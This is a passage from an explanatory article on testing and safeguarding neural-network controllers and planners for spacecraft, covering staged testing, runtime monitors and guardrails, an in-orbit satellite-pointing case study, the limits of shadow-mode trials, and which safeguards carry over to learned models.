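1. **Simulation:** The model first runs with textbook physics, which is fast enough for thousands of trials, and then with a detailed simulation checked against spacecraft data.
2. **Flight processor:** The model runs on the spacecraft's type of processor, connected to the simulator. This exposes problems with timing and message formats.
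3. **Hardware:** Engineers add real parts, such as the attitude control board and reaction wheels.
4. **Robotic emulation:** Robot arms, drones or low-friction platforms imitate the spacecraft's motion. If one metre in the laboratory stands for a kilometre in space, an error of one centimetre becomes ten metres, so the model has to cope with a lot of noise.
5. **Orbit:** The model controls the real spacecraft.

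All the tests are closed-loop, meaning the model's output changes the spacecraft's state, and the new state becomes the model's next input. Traditional tests often feed the software recorded data instead, which can show that the code runs but not where a series of decisions would lead.

Two further layers of software operate during the flight. A monitor, which Hobbs and colleagues call a watchdog, uses the activity inside the neural network to predict how well the network will perform. It also warns when conditions differ from those in the simulations used to build the monitor. A guardrail enforces hard limits. It passes safe commands and either modifies unsafe ones or switches to a simpler backup controller. The guardrail checks only what a command would do, so it works even if nobody can explain why the network produced that command.

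### A neural network points a satellite

Hobbs and colleagues applied the framework to a network that controlled the orientation of a small satellite. The network had to keep a sensor pointed within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. It output the directions the satellite should face, and ordinary control software turned the satellite.

The team ran thousands of textbook simulations, ten tests on the flight processor, and eight tests with hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in calculating the commands, and showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns. The team skipped robotic emulation, mainly because the network did not have to interpret sensor data.

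In orbit, the network kept the sensor at a safe angle from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into the test, it turned the sensor more than 30 degrees from the chosen direction to do so. This was not necessarily a failure. The sensor can point up to 30 degrees to the far side of the chosen direction, so it can meet both requirements only while

*angle between the Sun and the chosen direction ≥ 45° − 30° = 15°*

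If the Sun comes any closer, the network has to give up one requirement, and avoiding the Sun is the right choice.

The monitor's prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the sensor left its permitted range. That would be a useful warning. But one such event is little evidence of how often the monitor would raise false alarms, or how it would respond if the network made a bad decision.

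The satellite's attitude in the ground tests was usually within five degrees of its attitude in flight, with the largest differences just after big turns. This is good evidence that the simulators represented the satellite well. However, the team made the comparison after the flight, using the satellite's real starting position, and a prediction made days earlier would have matched less closely. Hobbs and colleagues left the guardrail's results for a later paper, so the case study does not show how well the hard limits worked.

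The network came from research at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). AFRL describes a flight, probably the same one, in which a network transmitted to a small satellite controlled the satellite's orientation within a single orbit and without human intervention.

The University of Würzburg in Germany has also tested a neural attitude controller in orbit. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it too was trained with reinforcement learning, but it worked at a lower level, directly commanding the reaction wheels and the magnetorquers, which are electromagnets that turn a satellite by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field.

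### Closer to mission planning

Attitude control is a much narrower task than mission planning. An attitude controller determines how to point the satellite, while a planner determines what the satellite should look at, when, and what to give up in exchange. The controller gets feedback within seconds or minutes, but if a planner fills the recorder in the morning, the consequences may not appear until the afternoon. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that early experiments used attitude control because it is easier to train and safer to test than control of a spacecraft's movement through space. A badly pointed satellite may temporarily lose power or radio contact, but a wrong thruster firing can cause a collision.

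Two other flights came closer to planning. Advanced Space, which operates the small lunar orbiter CAPSTONE, used an onboard neural network to design a manoeuvre, and a separate onboard safety check then validated it. A software failure had interrupted the first attempt and tested the spacecraft's error handling.

Shield AI (2026) reports a broader test in which its software, Hivemind, ran on a satellite in low Earth orbit and balanced imaging requests against battery charge, pointing and the satellite's health. The satellite led a group of six, with the other five simulated. In 24 hours it carried out 189 commands that Hivemind had generated and a separate program had approved. The figure leaves out any commands that the second program rejected, and a count of those would better show how much supervision Hivemind needed. The company calls Hivemind an "AI pilot", but that label alone does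 not mean that a trained network made every choice.

### Solo and the limits of shadow mode

The asteroid-mining company AstroForge plans to introduce its autonomy system, Solo, in two stages. Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, reports that Solo will first run in shadow mode on a probe called DeepSpace-2. A second mission, Autonomy-1, is then meant to fly in 2027 without any commands from the ground after it separates from its rocket.

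AstroForge says this would be a first, but Pioneer 4 also flew without ground commands. The new part would be software that makes decisions throughout a mission.

Neither AstroForge mission has flown. AstroForge's *DeepSpace-2* describes a 200 kg spacecraft that is scheduled to launch in the last quarter of 2026 and photograph an asteroid as it flies past. But the probe is due to travel with IM-3, Intuitive Machines' Moon lander, and Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026) reports that NASA now lists IM-3 for early 2027. Zacks Equity Research's *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook* gives the target as March or April. DeepSpace-2 will presumably slip as well unless AstroForge finds another rocket. That would leave the company at most about ten months to collect results in shadow mode and act on them before Autonomy-1, if that mission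 keeps its 2027 date.

In shadow mode, engineers can see whether the software crashes, runs too slowly, misreads real sensors or proposes something impossible. They can also compare its choices with the operators', but a difference does not show who was right, because the spacecraft carried out only the operators' choices.

The main limit is that the software's choices never affect the spacecraft. Suppose operators make sure that a probe's battery is at 80% every morning. In shadow mode, a model proposes a day's work that would use two percentage points more charge than the solar panels can replace. The proposal would leave the battery at 78%, which looks harmless. The next morning the battery is at 80% again, because the probe followed the operators' plan. If the model were in control and made the same mistake every day, the charge after 25 days would be

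*80 − 25 × 2 = 30%*

The model might plan less work as the battery's charge falls, or it might handle a low battery badly. Shadow mode can't show which, because careful operators never let the battery get that low. The more careful they are, the fewer difficult situations the model is tested in. This gap in testing matters especially for learned models, which can behave unpredictably in conditions unlike their training.

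Closed-loop simulation can fill part of the gap because the model's choices affect the situations it faces next, but the results are only as good as the simulator's match to the spacecraft. Filling the rest requires giving the model control of a real spacecraft, preferably of one function for a short time. Going straight from shadow mode to a whole mission without ground commands would skip that stage. AstroForge could reduce the risk by keeping a command link that it does not intend to use, which DART's designers chose not to do.

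### Which safeguards carry over?

Safeguards that check a planner's output mostly still work when the planner is a learned model, but those that depend on reading or editing the planner's rules mostly do not.

| Safeguard | Planner with written rules | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the rules | Engineers can read each constraint | Usually not possible |
| Limiting the running time | Needs analysis of the algorithm | Easy for a small network, harder for a language model |
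| Testing in simulation | Useful if the simulator is accurate | Useful, but training may have built in the simulator's errors |
| Checking each plan with separate software | Works | Works just as well |
| Explaining a decision | Software can name the constraint that ruled out an activity | The explanation may not match the real cause |
| Correcting a fault | Change a rule and repeat the affected tests | Often means retraining, then repeating most tests |
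| Returning to the old method | Works if people keep it ready | The same |

Checking each output is the most valuable of these. The onboard checker that Mussot and colleagues proposed would need no changes. JPL's digital twin and the rover's hazard avoidance gave Claude's routes similar protection. Claude's review of its own work was less independent, because the same misunderstanding could affect both the route and the review.

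A separate checker needs its own written model of what the spacecraft can safely do, so a team that adopts a learned planner still has to write down constraints. Checking also gets harder at higher levels of control. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a guardrail with access to low-level commands can make small corrections and enforce several limits at once. One that works only with waypoints has to change the request or switch to a backup, intervenes more often than necessary, and can't directly limit things like torque. A guardrail for a whole mission plan would be even further from the hardware and would need to predict battery charge, temperature and memory hours ahead.

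Pairwise testing, which JPL used for EO-1, also works less well. It still suits a small attitude controller, which has few inputs. But an orbital image has millions of pixels, and nobody can list the combinations that matter. Testers would have to choose varied terrain instead, and could easily leave out the kind that causes errors.

A network's past successes are weaker evidence of its reliability after retraining, which can change its response to situations unrelated to the original fault. When JPL corrected one rule in EO-1's planner, by contrast, the other rules stayed the same. For now, Hobbs and colleagues expect models to be trained only on the ground and stay fixed in flight, which leaves time to test them. Later, operators may send regular updates, and eventually a model may train on the spacecraft itself. Engineers would then have little chance to test a new version before it took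 control, and they have not yet worked out how to verify it.
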